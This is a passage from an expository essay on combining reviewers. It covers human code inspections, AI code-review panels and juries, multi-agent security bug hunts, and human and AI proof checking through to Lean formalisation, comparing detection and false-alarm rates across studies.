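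Porter and Votta report that scenario reviewers found more of the faults they were assigned and no fewer of the others. Each reviewer still worked on the whole document and could notice faults outside their own class, so the teams did not rely completely on their specialists. Dividing a document by pages would remove this second chance to find a fault.

However, scenario reviewers had more detailed instructions than anyone else, as well as different assignments. The experiment didn't include a team in which all three people followed the same detailed procedure, which would have helped to separate the two effects. The professional sample was also small, with six teams and only four inspections that used scenarios.

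Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results. Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original researchers' materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped, though they confirmed that meetings did not improve detection. In the 2004 experiment with 54 students, a related method called perspective-based reading did no better than a checklist. Reviewers using this method read from the viewpoints of different people who will use the document.

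More recent security research gives some support to the idea that a narrow search helps. In one experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it after being warned that it was there. In another, with 146 participants, a prompt helped people notice that a program failed to check its input properly, but many still missed the problem unless the code made the possible attack obvious. Telling reviewers that a particular flaw exists helps more than assigning them a class of flaws that may be absent, so an assignment alone would probably help less than these experiments suggest. The experiments also suggest a limit to dividing the work, since telling reviewers to look for a type of attack they don't understand won't make them specialists in it.

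### Security flaws and "many eyes"

Many open-source developers believe that letting anyone inspect their code makes it safer. The programmer Eric Raymond expressed this idea as Linus' Law, which holds that with enough people looking, every bug becomes easy for someone to find. If the law is right, finding a bug is a disjunctive task in Steiner's terms.

Researchers analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size.

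The Chromium pattern does not establish that extra reviewers cause vulnerabilities, because Chromium's reviewers were not assigned at random, unlike those in Porter and colleagues' experiment at Lucent. Developers may ask more people to check code that is complicated or exposed to attack. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, also found that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release. If such files also get more reviewers, the Chromium pattern could appear even if the reviews themselves do no harm.

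There is evidence that review helps with ordinary bugs. A study of three other open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, estimated that components with low participation in reviews had up to five additional defects after release. Low coverage, where more changes went in without any review, was associated with up to two. These figures are also correlations. They suggest that reviewing code and participating properly both matter, but they don't show that a tenth reviewer is useful.

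Chromium's reviewers catch some security problems and miss others. In *A Security Perspective on Code Review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) examined 114 security issues that reviews had caught and 71 that they had missed. The researchers collected the two sets separately, so these counts don't give a detection rate. Security defects can get through even when review is mandatory. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied such defects in Chromium OS, a related operating system.

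One likely reason is that many reviewers are not looking for security problems. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about how they review code. Most did not mention security at first when describing what they focus on. Reviewers who all concentrate on whether a feature works tend to miss the same security problems, so adding more of them helps little.

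The Chromium records fit this explanation. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. This could again reflect which files such people choose to review, but it points to experience more specific than years of programming. The hired developers' general experience did not predict their success, but reviewers may learn what an attack looks like by working on real vulnerabilities. A project with several reviewers would probably benefit more from making sure one of them has done this work than from adding another generalist.

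### Separate reading and joint decisions

Finding defects is the part of code review closest to an additive task, because reviewers can read separately and merge their lists. Discussion seems to add little at this stage beyond what more separate reading would.

The merged list then needs sorting. In the compiler project, only 13% of the issues reviewers noted in preparation were real defects. Between 35% and 40% concerned style or maintenance, and about half were false alarms. With four reviewers, an author could receive a long list of issues, most of which don't affect whether the program works.

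The meetings did only some of this sorting. They rejected about 26% of the issues, so they removed at most around half of the false alarms. Of the issues that remained, 22% led to no change, and the code's author discovered this only while trying to repair it, so much of the sorting happened without a discussion.

An author can often do this alone because a serious defect in code can be demonstrated. If a reviewer says that a certain input will crash the program, the author can try that input. Porter and colleagues found that style issues mostly came from conflicting views about coding conventions, which some reviewers always raised and others never did. No test can show who is right in these disputes, but a written standard or an automatic tool can settle them without a meeting.

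Lucent later tried dropping the meeting. Its web-based system, HyperCode, showed each reviewer's comments to the others almost immediately, and the author could start repairs as soon as a comment appeared. According to Porter and Votta, early results suggested that this shortened inspections by about 25% with no apparent loss in defects found. In an industrial case study of about 3,000 inspections, those without meetings also did as well as those with them.

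Some objections still need a conversation because one person has to explain something to the other. The author may reject a comment because the reviewer has misunderstood the design, or the reviewer may see a problem that the author doesn't recognise. Dropping such an objection without an answer could leave a real defect in the code. A team can limit its discussion to these cases if reviewers first record their objections separately and the author replies to each one.

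## AI code review: repeated readings and mixed panels

In human inspections, reviewers found more defects by reading separately and merging their lists than by holding meetings. This arrangement is easy to extend with AI models, since a team can have one model read the same code ten times or send the code to several models at once. The team can then merge the reports into one list, block the code if any reading flags a problem, or accept it only if every model approves. The last two are the same any-objection rule, but researchers have tested them on different tasks.

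### Merging up to ten reports

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested merging AI reviews on 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had requested substantial changes to half of the pull requests, an average of 1.9 each, and none to the other half. AI reviewers examined each pull request as it stood before the first human review. Another model then checked which human requests the AI comments matched.

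The main measure was F1, which balances precision and recall. Precision is the share of AI comments that match a human request, and recall is the share of human requests that the comments match, so recall is a detection rate. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zeng and colleagues ran the same reviewing tool several times on each pull request, then instructed a model to combine the reports, keeping valid points and discarding mistakes. With ten readings by Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 rose from 15.25% to 21.91%, a relative increase of 43.67%.

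Almost all of the increase came from recall, which rose from 13.9% to 30.4%. The F1 formula implies that precision stayed at about 17%, so roughly five comments in six still matched nothing the humans had asked for. Because there were more comments, the number of unmatched comments rose from about 0.65 to 1.4 per pull request. Some of these may describe real problems that the humans didn't mention. The merging step probably filtered out some mistakes, because simply joining ten lists would usually add mistakes faster than correct findings, but it didn't make the average comment more trustworthy.

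Rereading helped because each reading found different things. Five runs of one model had only 27 correct findings in common. Discussion between agents did less well. One of the tools tested has two agents, one looking for formatting problems and the other for functional defects, that debate before writing a report. Its average F1 was 9.2%, compared with 12.5% for a single model with a simple prompt. The tools' prompts differed in other ways too, so the debate may not have caused the lower score.

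### Counting any objection

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, applied the any-objection rule to programs written by an AI model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Each problem came with visible tests, which the model was given, and hidden tests. Dong counted a program as defective if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. This gave 110 defective programs. Another 910 passed every test, and Dong sampled 150 of them. Dong gave the reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the specification, the visible tests and the program. A program counted as flagged if the reviewer reported at least one problem serious enough to block it.

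A single reading flagged 10.7% of the defective programs, while 30.0% were flagged by at least one of eight readings. If the readings had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%, so they mostly missed the same programs. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so detection had not yet levelled off.

Dong then pooled twenty readings from three models: eight by Terra, eight by Haiku (the model that wrote the programs) and four by the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Together they flagged 48.2% of defective programs, but also 36.0% of sound ones. Haiku ran at a setting that made it give nearly the same verdict every time, so Dong estimates the pool was equivalent to about thirteen readings.

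The table applies the measured rates to all 1,020 programs. The 4.5% false-alarm rate for a single reading follows from Dong's other figures.

| Readings | Defective flagged | Sound flagged | Difference (points) | Defects caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by Terra | 10.7% | 4.5% | 6 | 12 | 41 |
| Eight by Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 14 | 33 | 146 |
| Twenty by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 12 | 53 | 328 |
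| Four by Astra | 32.7% | 10.7% | 22 | 36 | 97 |
| Eight by Terra with an extra instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 24 | 67 | 334 |

Going from eight readings to twenty caught 20 more defects but also raised about 180 more false alarms. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (Youden's J) is a better guide to skill than the detection rate alone, because a panel that flagged 36% of programs at random would also catch 36% of the defective ones. This difference was no larger for twenty readings than for eight.

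The extra instruction in the last row was one sentence telling Terra to look for what the visible tests do not cover. With it, eight readings caught more defects than the pool of twenty did without it, at almost the same false-alarm rate. Dong did not test the two arrangements against each other, but the gap of nearly 13 points suggests that a reviewer's instructions can matter more than the number of readings.

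A detection rate also depends on what counts as an objection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, against Terra's 33. It also flagged far fewer of the sound programs, 3.3%. When Dong counted every problem the models reported, including those they graded as minor, Sonnet's detection rate rose to 59.1% and Terra's only to 34.5%, with false-alarm rates of 34.0% for Sonnet and 19.3% for Terra. Detection rates alone don't show which model is the better reviewer, because the two models struck different balances between missed defects and false alarms.

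Some flags on sound programs may have been correct, since hidden tests can miss a fault. To check this, Dong had Terra read the 150 sound programs again, eight times each, and it flagged 20. Dong then ran the inputs mentioned in Terra's objections through each flagged program and a reference solution. The results differed for 2 of the 20 programs and matched for 9, and the objections to the other 9 contained no usable input. Most of the false alarms therefore remain unexplained, but there is little sign that they caught real faults.

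### Why half the defects escaped

Of the 110 defective programs, 57 were not flagged in any of the twenty readings. Two AI raters agreed that for 44 of these 57, the specification did not determine the behavior the hidden tests expected. For example, a specification might ask for the largest number in a list without mentioning empty lists, while a hidden test expects 0 for an empty list. A program that reports an error for an empty list would fail the test, but a careful reviewer would have no grounds to object.

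In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, such a problem does not contain enough information for a solution, so nobody can demonstrate the right answer. Adding reviewers can't supply the missing information, although one of them may guess it.

The figure of 44 is uncertain. An earlier classification attributed 46 of the 57 misses to unusual inputs that the visible tests never tried, and the result reversed when the raters were asked about the specification first. One of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study for Dong. A third model, answering a slightly different question, rated 38 of the 57 specifications unclear, but it gave conflicting answers on 4 of the 11 programs it rated twice.

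Unclear specifications also can't be the whole explanation. When Dong extended the search to forty readings by six reviewer set-ups, the number of programs that nobody flagged fell from 57 to 32. Reviewers flagged 43 of the 68 defective programs that both raters had linked to unclear specifications at least once, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Chance explains some of the other misses. A reviewer with a 5% chance of noticing a defect on each independent reading would miss it in all twenty readings 36% of the time.

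Dong also tried repairing the specifications. For each of 32 missed programs, a model added one rule to the specification, knowing which inputs had failed but not the expected outputs. Terra then reread the same code and correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32 defects, compared with none under the original wording and none when the added text was irrelevant. In the other 23 cases, the new rule contradicted the hidden tests, and Terra diagnosed none of those defects. The nine successes came from only five problems, too few to be conclusive. Still, if a panel keeps missing defects, its instructions should probably be checked for a clear description of correct work before more reviewers are added.

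### Unanimous juries for database queries

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, studied juries that accept code only if every member approves. They wrote 82 questions about an online shop's database and had 15 open models turn each one into a query. The six best models then judged one another's queries, 492 in all. A query counted as correct only if it returned the same result as a human-written query on each of ten different databases. Ullah and Serwadda tried every possible jury of one to six judges.

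Individual judges varied widely. The most lenient accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of wrong ones. The best juries of two or three accepted almost all correct queries and slightly under 60% of wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but rejected many more correct ones than the smaller juries did. The only jury of six accepted even fewer wrong queries and rejected even more correct ones.

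Youden's J was just under 0.4 for the best single judges and slightly higher for the best pairs and trios. If two judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, both would accept the same wrong query only 36% of the time. The small improvement suggests that the judges mostly accepted the same wrong queries.

The choice of judges mattered at every jury size. Juries that included OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, often ranked near the top, and those with the weaker models tended to rank near the bottom. One weaker model, Code Llama 34B, was no better than chance at judging its own queries, while gpt-oss-120b judged those same queries very well, with a J above 0.8. The estimates for wrong queries are probably rough because five of the six judges had answered almost every question correctly, which left few wrong queries to test them on.

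### When reviewers reject too much

Requiring unanimous approval makes sense only if missed defects are the main problem. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found that false alarms were the main problem in reviews of hardware code, which describes the circuits of a chip. Twelve models each judged 114 faulty modules and 114 correct ones written to the same specifications. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. A panel of such reviewers would have few misses to correct, and their false alarms would add up if approval had to be unanimous.

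Voting did little here, though it could in principle remove false alarms. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module and took the majority. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points, because all five verdicts were identical on 93% to 94% of modules. A majority vote among three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, the same as the best single model. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports that, for software, the panel selected after a search through many ways of pooling AI reviewers also tied with the strongest single reviewer.

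Asking for reasoning before the verdict did more for the weaker models. Under Mahmud's standard prompt, models gave a verdict and then a reason. When they had to reason step by step first, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules. With the same change, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 98.2%, matching the best three-model panel that Mahmud could pick with hindsight.

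Repeated readings varied a great deal in Zeng and colleagues' test and hardly at all in Mahmud's, probably because the tasks differ. A large change contains dozens of things a model could comment on, so its comments differ from one reading to the next, whereas a single verdict on a short module usually stays the same. Rereading is therefore more promising for an open-ended search than for a yes-or-no judgment.

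### What running the code adds

The clearest failure of a large panel occurred in Agarwal's 31-day hunt for security flaws, described in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). More than 80 AI agents took part in the first search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They reported a padding oracle, a flaw that lets an attacker decode a secret message by sending altered copies and watching how the program responds to each. Agarwal writes that all the agents endorsed the finding, but the detailed account describes a unanimous verdict by ten dedicated reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter.

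Another agent, starting without the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases, and found that the flaw did not exist. The attack requires the program to respond differently to two kinds of altered message, but the responses were identical. The reviewers had all assumed that a message with valid padding must yield the real key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key. That key fails a later check, and the program responds as it does to invalid padding.

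Ten agreeing opinions added little here because they all came from the same false assumption. The test measured what the program did and didn't depend on that assumption, so it could show that every reviewer was wrong.

A panel can be just as wrong when it rejects a flaw. In Little CMS, an image-colour library, Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed a possible overflow because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file, which an attacker could hardly deliver. Another agent, assigned to find ways to make the flaw matter, produced a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. Running code would not have changed the panel's verdict unless someone had first thought of a smaller input.

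Tests can also mislead. One of Agarwal's test programs appeared to confirm a leak in another library, wolfSSL, but it had detected its own calculation. After the OpenSSL failure, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security flaw, and kept reviewers from a second model family as a further check. These reviewers eliminated about five false findings that had passed every other check, roughly 3% of all those eliminated. Agarwal did not test the method with individual parts removed, so each part's contribution is uncertain.

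Dong's work on scientific results shows that automatic checks and AI reviewers can each catch faults the other misses. Dong planted faults in 74 reports of calculations. In 49 of them, the report disagreed with its own data files or log, and a program that compared the numbers caught all 49. In the other 25, the same false number appeared everywhere, so the program caught none. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of these, usually by working out the answer from the code. Dividing the work between these two kinds of reviewer gains far more than adding a second copy of either would.

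Running tests can also filter reviewers' objections. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs on one set of problems when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault. They propose running tests on both the original program and the reviewer's suggested fix. If the original passes, the tests give the objection no support. A team can then ask its reviewers to be suspicious without having a person read every complaint.

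### Models that review and rewrite each other's code

Developers often have one model write a program and another correct it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft.

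| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Review helped when the weaker model wrote the draft and did harm when the weaker model made the final revision. In one harmful case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with a new one that failed the tests. At least one of Claude's repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading software from reading GPT-5.5's program.

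The damage came from letting the reviewer overwrite the draft. Keeping both Claude's drafts and GPT-5.5's revisions, with tests good enough to pick the correct version, would have solved 109 of the 116 problems (94.0%) instead of 82.8%. Claude's drafts with its own revisions would also have solved 109, so even with perfect tests the weaker reviewer would have helped no more than a second reading by Claude.

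### Cost against a stronger single reviewer

No study gave a panel and a stronger single reviewer the same budget. Zeng and colleagues came closest, comparing five merged readings by Gemini 2.5 Flash with one reading by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The merged readings scored slightly higher, with an F1 of 20.5% against 19.4%, and cost about 37% less, at $0.0037 per pull request against $0.0059.

Weaker reviewers do succeed here, but their lead is only about one point of F1. A single reading by GPT-5 scored 20.9%, though Zeng and colleagues don't compare its cost. Five merged readings by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.8%, so a team that can afford to reread with the stronger model is better off doing so. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones have different prices and abilities.

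In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Claude alone solved more problems than either mixed pair and cost about half as much as the better pair. But the experiment included writing the program as well as reviewing it, so it does not directly test a review panel. Dong, Mahmud, and Ullah and Serwadda did not compare panels with stronger reviewers at equal cost. Dong also notes that the audit study did not compare any two models at the same false-alarm rate.

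The false-alarm rate may matter more than the price of the models. If a developer costs $60 an hour and takes one minute to dismiss a wrong comment, that comment costs a dollar, about 270 times as much as Zeng and colleagues' five readings. One extra false alarm would therefore cost far more than the fifth of a cent a panel might save on model fees.

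## Proof checking: one valid objection is enough

Each step in a proof is supposed to follow from earlier steps, the assumptions or published results, so several people can check different steps at the same time. If the proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, they can't test an objection by running it, as programmers often can with code. But when someone points to a step that doesn't follow, others who know the field can usually see the problem for themselves.

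Finding a gap is therefore a disjunctive task, because only one reviewer has to find it and the others can then confirm it, while certifying the whole proof is conjunctive and requires every step to be checked correctly. This is why two well-known cases of refereeing turned out very differently.

### Six referees for Wiles

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The manuscript had about 200 pages and drew on several specialised fields. Simon Singh's book *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997) describes how the journal editor, Barry Mazur, appointed six referees and assigned each one chapter.

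Nick Katz, a colleague of Wiles at Princeton, checked the third chapter line by line over the summer, with help from Luc Illusie in Paris, and emailed Wiles whenever a step was unclear. Wiles could answer most of these questions quickly, but in late August Katz asked one that Wiles could not answer. Wiles had extended a method of Kolyvagin and Flach to bound the size of an algebraic object, and the extension did not work in every case the proof needed. Wiles and a former student, Richard Taylor, found a way around the gap in September 1994.

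The other five referees found nothing as serious, but a vote would have been pointless, since none of them was responsible for chapter 3. Katz's objection was enough because Wiles could see that it was right.

Katz had heard Wiles lecture on much of this material earlier in 1993 without noticing the gap. This is only one case, but the reviewer and the argument were the same both times, which suggests that people find more errors when they have a short stretch of text and time to question every line. Dividing the work also carried a risk, because no other referee was assigned to look for the gap if Katz missed it again. All six referees were leading specialists, so the case is limited evidence of how weaker reviewers would do.

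### Twelve referees for Hales

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of a student, Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

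In 2003, after about four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They had checked many individual statements, some of which took weeks, and found every one correct. They could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

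Finding no mistakes in a sample of a proof's steps is weak evidence that the whole proof is correct, though it is good evidence that the proof is not full of mistakes. Suppose a proof has 1,000 statements and exactly one is false. Referees who check 300 of them at random and make no errors have a 70% chance of missing the false one. More referees could have checked more of Hales's proof, but they would have had to check all of it to certify it.

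Hales then organised a project to check every step by computer, which finished in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts.

### Three ways to reread a proof

AI models can read proofs repeatedly without running out of energy, but a single reading misses many errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested three ways of using extra readings. All three follow the any-objection rule, so a proof fails as soon as one check reports an error:

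- In simple verification, the model reads the whole proof several times.
- In vertical verification, software cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines, and a separate check concentrates on each chunk.
- In progressive verification, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops when it finds an error, so proofs with obvious mistakes cost little to reject.

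The researchers used competition problems for most of their tests. Their main collection had 300 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). People had marked each solution out of seven, and only those with full marks counted as correct.

Majority voting made almost no difference to accuracy, however many readings the researchers added, while simple verification improved steadily. Huang and colleagues explain that a reviewer is unlikely to notice an error on any one reading, so a vote tends to overrule the few readings in which it was found.

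Voting can fail in this way even when a model catches most flawed proofs, because some flaws are easier to see than others. Suppose 60% of flawed proofs contain an easy flaw, which the model notices on 95% of readings, and the other 40% contain a hard flaw, which it notices on only 25%. A single reading catches 67% of all flawed proofs. A majority vote of seven independent readings catches nearly all the proofs with easy flaws but only 7% of those with hard flaws, or 63% overall. Under the any-objection rule, the same seven readings catch 95% overall.

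Dividing the proof also helped. Vertical verification, which reads each chunk closely only once, found more errors than a single reading of the whole proof. It sometimes beat repeated whole readings that used similar computing power, although its results varied between collections. Progressive verification did best overall and used computing power more efficiently than having the same model reason longer in a single reading.

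Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with one ordinary reading and with progressive verification of up to seven checks (one of the whole proof, two of halves and four of quarters). The balanced score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages above it. The 67.5% is not in their table but can be calculated from the other two figures for a single reading.

| | One reading | Progressive verification |
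|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 67.5% | 84.2% |
| Correct proofs accepted | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| Balanced score | 0.780 | 0.849 |

These gains are smaller than you might expect from seven checks. Two independent readings of the whole proof would reject 89% of flawed proofs and accept 85% of correct ones. The seven checks did slightly worse on flawed proofs and about the same on correct ones. One reason is that four of the seven cover only a quarter of the text. The model probably also overlooks many of the same errors each time, like the AI code reviewers that missed the same defects on every reading.

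Whether progressive verification is worthwhile depends on how many proofs are flawed. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, it catches about 83 more flawed proofs than one reading does but wrongly rejects 33 more correct ones. If only 50 are flawed, it catches about 8 more and wrongly rejects about 63 more.

### Which objections were real

The false-alarm figures depend on the human marks being right. To test this, Huang and colleagues examined up to 20 proofs per model that human graders had given full marks but progressive verification had rejected. They sorted the objections into critical errors, minor errors that are easy to fix, and nonsense based on a misunderstanding.

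| Model | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of the 50 cases from the first three models, the objection was to a critical error that the human markers had missed. GPT-5-mini rejected about one in seven of the proofs with full marks. If these 20 cases are typical, it rejected only about 3% of full-mark proofs without good reason. The any-objection rule therefore leads this model to far fewer wrongful rejections than the table of results suggests.

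The samples are small, and the researchers were judging the output of their own method. They also examined only one kind of disagreement, so their results don't show how often the markers correctly rejected proofs that the models accepted. The results therefore can't establish that the models were better judges than the markers.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, the result was the opposite. Of its 20 rejections, 18 were nonsense. Among the models Huang and colleagues tested, weaker ones generally gained more from progressive verification but also rejected more of the correct proofs.

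A committee of weak models therefore needs a mathematician to check its objections, so it can save the mathematician time but not replace them. Asking the same models to vote on the objections is a less promising way to filter them, because a model that misunderstood the problem may also misunderstand an objection.

Objections are also useful for improving a proof. In another experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote solutions to the six IMO problems of 2025, then checked and revised them until they passed. The researchers marked the final versions out of 42. Solutions scored 13 without any checking, 17 when they had to pass 12 whole readings, and 22 when they had to pass progressive verification with up to 15 checks. Progressive verification used about three quarters as much computation as the 12 readings. Almost all of the difference between 17 and 22 came from one problem, so this is weak evidence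 that progressive checks work better than whole readings. On another problem, the revised solutions scored lower than the original.

### Checking the parts and then the whole

Cutting a proof every few lines can separate a claim from the conditions it depends on. Suppose section 2 proves a fact about odd primes, and section 5 applies it to all primes, including 2. The reviewer of section 2 finds a correct proof, and so does a reviewer of section 5 who knows only that "section 2 proved this for primes." Both miss the error because neither can compare what section 2 proved with what section 5 uses.

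Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, deal with this by making the connections explicit before anyone checks the parts. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and the argument from one to the other in ordinary language. The rewritten proof also records which modules use the conclusions of which others, and these dependencies must not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments.

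The model then checks each module separately. It takes the other modules' conclusions as given, but must confirm that the current module meets the conditions of any conclusion it uses. In the example about primes, the reviewer of section 5 would see the premise "p is odd" and could object that the prime 2 is even. The method caught a similar error in a solution to an Olympiad problem. An earlier result showed only that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later step used it as though all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign.

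Another model call, the calibrator, then reads all the objections and decides which ones matter. Users can set how strict it is, so that a proof need not fail because of a typo. The whole procedure can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

On 200 solutions to competition problems, the modular method and a direct reading of the whole proof both found about 90% of the incorrect steps when GPT-5.4 mini ran each of them eight times. The modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps than direct reading. Its advantage in finding errors was clearer on longer work. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later acknowledged, and the modular method found more of these than direct reading did. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs, and both reported several problems per paper that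 matched no acknowledged error, though some of these may be real.

The researchers also tested the method on 16 proofs written by AI systems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. With the stronger GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct reading, a difference of only about three errors. About 77% of the modular method's objections were correct, almost the same as for direct reading. Further runs raised the modular method to 71% but added almost nothing to direct reading, which suggests that direct reading missed the same errors each time.

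These gains depended on more than dividing the proof. When the researchers had the model grade each original step in isolation, without rewriting the proof, results on the competition problems were worse than with the full method. Results were also worse when they kept the modules but removed either the calibrator or the check that the rewritten proof matched the original. Without that check, a model might repair a gap while rewriting, and the reviewers would then approve an argument the author never gave.

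A proof can also have correct modules but prove the wrong theorem. Barkallah and colleagues therefore compared the main theorem of each of the 16 AI-written proofs with the assigned problem before checking any modules. This comparison can come first because it needs only the two statements. Errors in how the modules fit together are harder to rule out in advance because they depend on what each module proves.

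*Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses many calls to a model to write long proofs. The system divides a proof into sections, and a local reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it relies on. Once all the sections have passed, several reviewers independently read the assembled proof alongside the original problem.

Lin and colleagues list the ways sections that each look sound can still fail as a proof. A section may use an earlier result under the wrong assumptions. A symbol or definition may change meaning between sections, or every section may leave out the same case. The final conclusion may also differ from what the problem requires. A reviewer who finds a conflict between two sections reports both, so that the system can repair either one. The system then checks the whole proof again, because a repair in one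 section can break another.

In these final reviews, one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, even if other reviewers say it looks fine. Requiring a concrete defect should reduce false alarms because vague doubts do not count, but the rule would be harder to apply to arguments whose flaw cannot be located in one place. Lin and colleagues report results only for the whole system, so the case for the final check is based on reasoning rather than a measured benefit.

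Voting did work for choosing between two proofs in the same study. One version of the system, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 54% of 300 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, and another, built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, solved 55%. Lin and colleagues then had Gemini 3.7 Flash write eight critiques of each proof from the first version. They kept the proof if the model judged it correct in at least five critiques, and otherwise used the second version's proof. This raised the success rate to 71%. Always making the right choice would have raised it to 77.3%.

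A vote suits this choice because the two possible mistakes are about equally serious. Wrongly rejecting one proof meant submitting another that was about as likely to be right. When a proof is being reviewed for publication, by contrast, wrongly accepting it puts a false theorem into the literature. The stronger GPT-5.6 Pro solved 68% of the problems directly. The nine-problem difference between it and the combined system could be due to chance, and the combined system made many more model calls. An automated grader scored all the proofs, and it had agreed with experts on just over 90% of a separate set.

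### What a computer check settles

A formal proof spells out every step in a language precise enough for a computer to check the proof against the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. People used to translate proofs into Lean by hand, but AI systems began doing this on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced that September, has 13 million lines, and Hales reports that the AI wrote them in 11 days.

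In formal checking, a computer checks every step, so nobody has to infer the quality of unread steps from a sample, the task that defeated the Kepler referees. Approval from a majority of experts or a panel of AI reviewers adds nothing to this check. The software can still have faults. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof, but people can look for such bugs once for all proofs instead of once for each.

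Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a short attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempt looks correct at first glance, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof, which Lean will accept.

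Sometimes the formal code and the paper contain different theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries.

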